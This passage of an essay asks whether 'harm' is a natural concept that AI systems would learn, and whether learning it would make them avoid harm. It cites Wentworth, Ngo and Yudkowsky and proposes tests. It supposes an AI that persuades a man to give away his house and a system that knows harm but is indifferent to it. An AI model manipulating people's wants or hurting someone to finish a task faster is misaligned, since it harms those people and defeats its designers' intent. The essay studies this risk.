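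Injury is similar, since a broken leg predicts pain, a limp and time off work. Loss of function also depends on the past. Hanser's accident victim and surgeon's patient have equally dim sight, but only the accident victim has lost any. Their different pasts are somewhat useful to a predictor, because the accident victim remembers what faces look like, while the surgeon's patient is still learning to recognise them.

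Feinberg understood harm as a setback to a person's interests. A system that predicts people needs to know what they want, for example to foresee that a man will fight an eviction. But *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* points out that people's goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, and that it is very hard to separate good advice from manipulation in a principled way. Suppose a system persuades the man that possessions are a burden, and he happily gives the house away. To predict this, the system needs to know how persuasion changes what he wants, but not whether giving the house away set back his interests.

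Causal responsibility is easier to divide. Choosing between actions requires knowing what each would lead to, so a capable system will keep but-for relations in some form. It has less need for verdicts about who caused what. To predict how cold the flat will be the next morning, a system must know whether the pipe burst and whether the valve is still shut. Once it knows these, the claim that the agent harmed the tenant doesn't help it predict the temperature, though it does help it predict whether she will sue.

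The baseline has the weakest claim to be natural. When Knight chokes Phil, Phil's throat is in the same state whether Knight would otherwise have left him alone or dismembered him. On the counterfactual account, Phil was harmed only in the first case, so nobody could tell from his condition whether he was harmed, which is a failure of redundancy. There may be evidence of Knight's temper elsewhere, but it could only show what he would have done, not whether to compare the choking with that or with leaving Phil alone.

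Some baselines are conventions that a system predicting human behaviour would still have to learn. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that American property law once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes would have made trespass routine, so the law changed. Measuring the air could not have shown where ownership stopped, but once airlines and courts follow a rule, anyone predicting flight paths needs to know it. Another commenter argues more generally that even an unnatural abstraction becomes useful for prediction if enough influential agents use it.

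### How much of the concept would last?

The most optimistic position is that harm is a natural enough concept for better models to keep it. Thane Ruthenis defends a general version of this in the comments on *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He argues that when people learned they were made of atoms and had no immortal souls, they kept valuing one another and redefined what they valued in the new terms. He suggests that values might even be defined as whatever survives such changes.

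Ngo is less confident. He thinks it is hard to go on valuing "not betting" after realising that every decision is a kind of bet, and suggests that happiness may not make much sense as a concept to someone who fully understands minds. If he is right about happiness, accounts of harm that depend on welfare face the same problem. One commenter replies that happiness is a real part of useful models of people, and that he doesn't want anything to model him without it. Another argues that medieval believers weren't persuaded to value soulless humans, but were replaced by people with a different concept. Ruthenis's definition leaves open whether avoiding harm is one of the values that last.

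Ngo's earlier essay, *Science-informed normativity* (2022), shows how the same kind of discovery can bring values together or drive them apart. An egoist cares only about his own pleasure, but if he accepts Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, he will start to care about people who are partly him. This brings him closer to a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's pleasure. But if two people who both refuse to coerce anyone come to see a person as many subagents with different aims, they could disagree about whether a guilty conscience coerces the rest of the mind. People who agree about harm could likewise come to disagree about whether one part of a mind can harm another.

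The second position is that harm has a natural core and conventional edges. A commenter on Wentworth's post thinks "trees" is more likely to be a natural abstraction than "justice", because ideas about justice depend on social instincts that evolved through a long and partly accidental history. Harm seems to contain both kinds of concept, with death and injury closer to trees and the baseline closer to justice. This position fits the ingredients of harm best, though setbacks to interests fall somewhere between the core and the edges.

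The third position is that values aren't natural abstractions. Wentworth thinks most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, comes from this question. As Wentworth reads him, Yudkowsky thinks AI systems will have concepts so alien that nobody could reliably translate human concepts into them. Wentworth gives this view roughly a 10–20% chance of being basically right, and says that if it is, it would be reasonable to be nearly certain of disaster.

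Yudkowsky's reply was narrower. He would not be surprised if an AI had recognisable thoughts about electrons, but he expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup. For example, "easy to understand" depends on what takes effort for a human, and an AI may have nothing like effort. He puts human values in this last group.

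Others answered that human nature is part of the environment for any system that has to predict humans, so such a system would need a model of what people find painful or unfair, just as it needs a model of electrons. This is a good argument about prediction, and harm to a person does depend on facts about that person. But it shows only that an AI would have a concept of what humans call harm, which may differ from the concept it uses to choose its own actions.

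### Knowing what harm is and avoiding it

A skilled torturer needs an accurate concept of harm to know what hurts, and a fraudster needs one to know which losses his victims will notice. Training a system to predict text rewards it for learning such a concept, because it can't continue a court report or a medical history well without one. The system gets the same reward whether it would avoid harm, cause it or ignore it.

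Better prediction could therefore improve a system's concept of harm without making the system any safer. The experiments that separated harmfulness from refusal inside language models give a small example, since training changed what the models would do but left their harmfulness scores almost unchanged. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes Nate Soares's worry that capabilities will at some point become much easier to generalise than values. Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree more on this issue than they do about concepts. Wentworth doesn't expect current training methods to point an AI reliably in any direction its builders intend, even if human concepts are natural.

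Natural abstractions would still make the task easier. If a system already represents harm as people understand it, designers can connect its choices to that representation without first having to supply the concept. But they would also have to specify which representation they meant. A system guided by what people *call* harm would follow every change in how they use the word, including changes it had caused. If it relied instead on its own best account of injury and welfare, it might ignore a loss that people reasonably mind.

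### What would count as evidence?

Wentworth and Lorell cite several reasons to think that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers can merge separately trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 finding by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that vision models and language models represented the same things in more similar ways as the models improved. The similarity was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1.

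Other results are evidence against convergence. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen found that copies of one language model generalised differently after separate training runs. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that small networks trained on the same mathematical task learned different representations, even with the same design and the same data in the same order. None of these studies were about harm.

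A more direct test would use two systems with as little shared training as possible, such as one trained on ordinary writing and another trained on medical records and video with no moral vocabulary. Researchers could use ordinary injuries to build a translation between the systems' internal representations, then try it on hard cases such as Phil's choking, Robin's golf clubs and Mia's birth. If the translation worked on the hard cases too, that would be strong evidence that harm is a single natural concept. If it worked only for injuries, that would support the view that harm has a natural core with boundaries set by convention. If it failed even for injuries but worked for concepts like "tree", the sceptics would have a good case.

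Researchers could also look for systems that predict equally well but disagree about harm. If two systems gave the same forecasts for every available act but opposite answers about whether Batman had harmed Robin, better forecasts could not settle the disagreement. If such disagreements became rarer as systems with different training improved, that would be evidence for convergence.

Neither test would show whether a system was guided by its concept of harm. To find out, researchers would have to give it tasks that it could finish faster by hurting someone, check that it recognised the harm, and see what it did.
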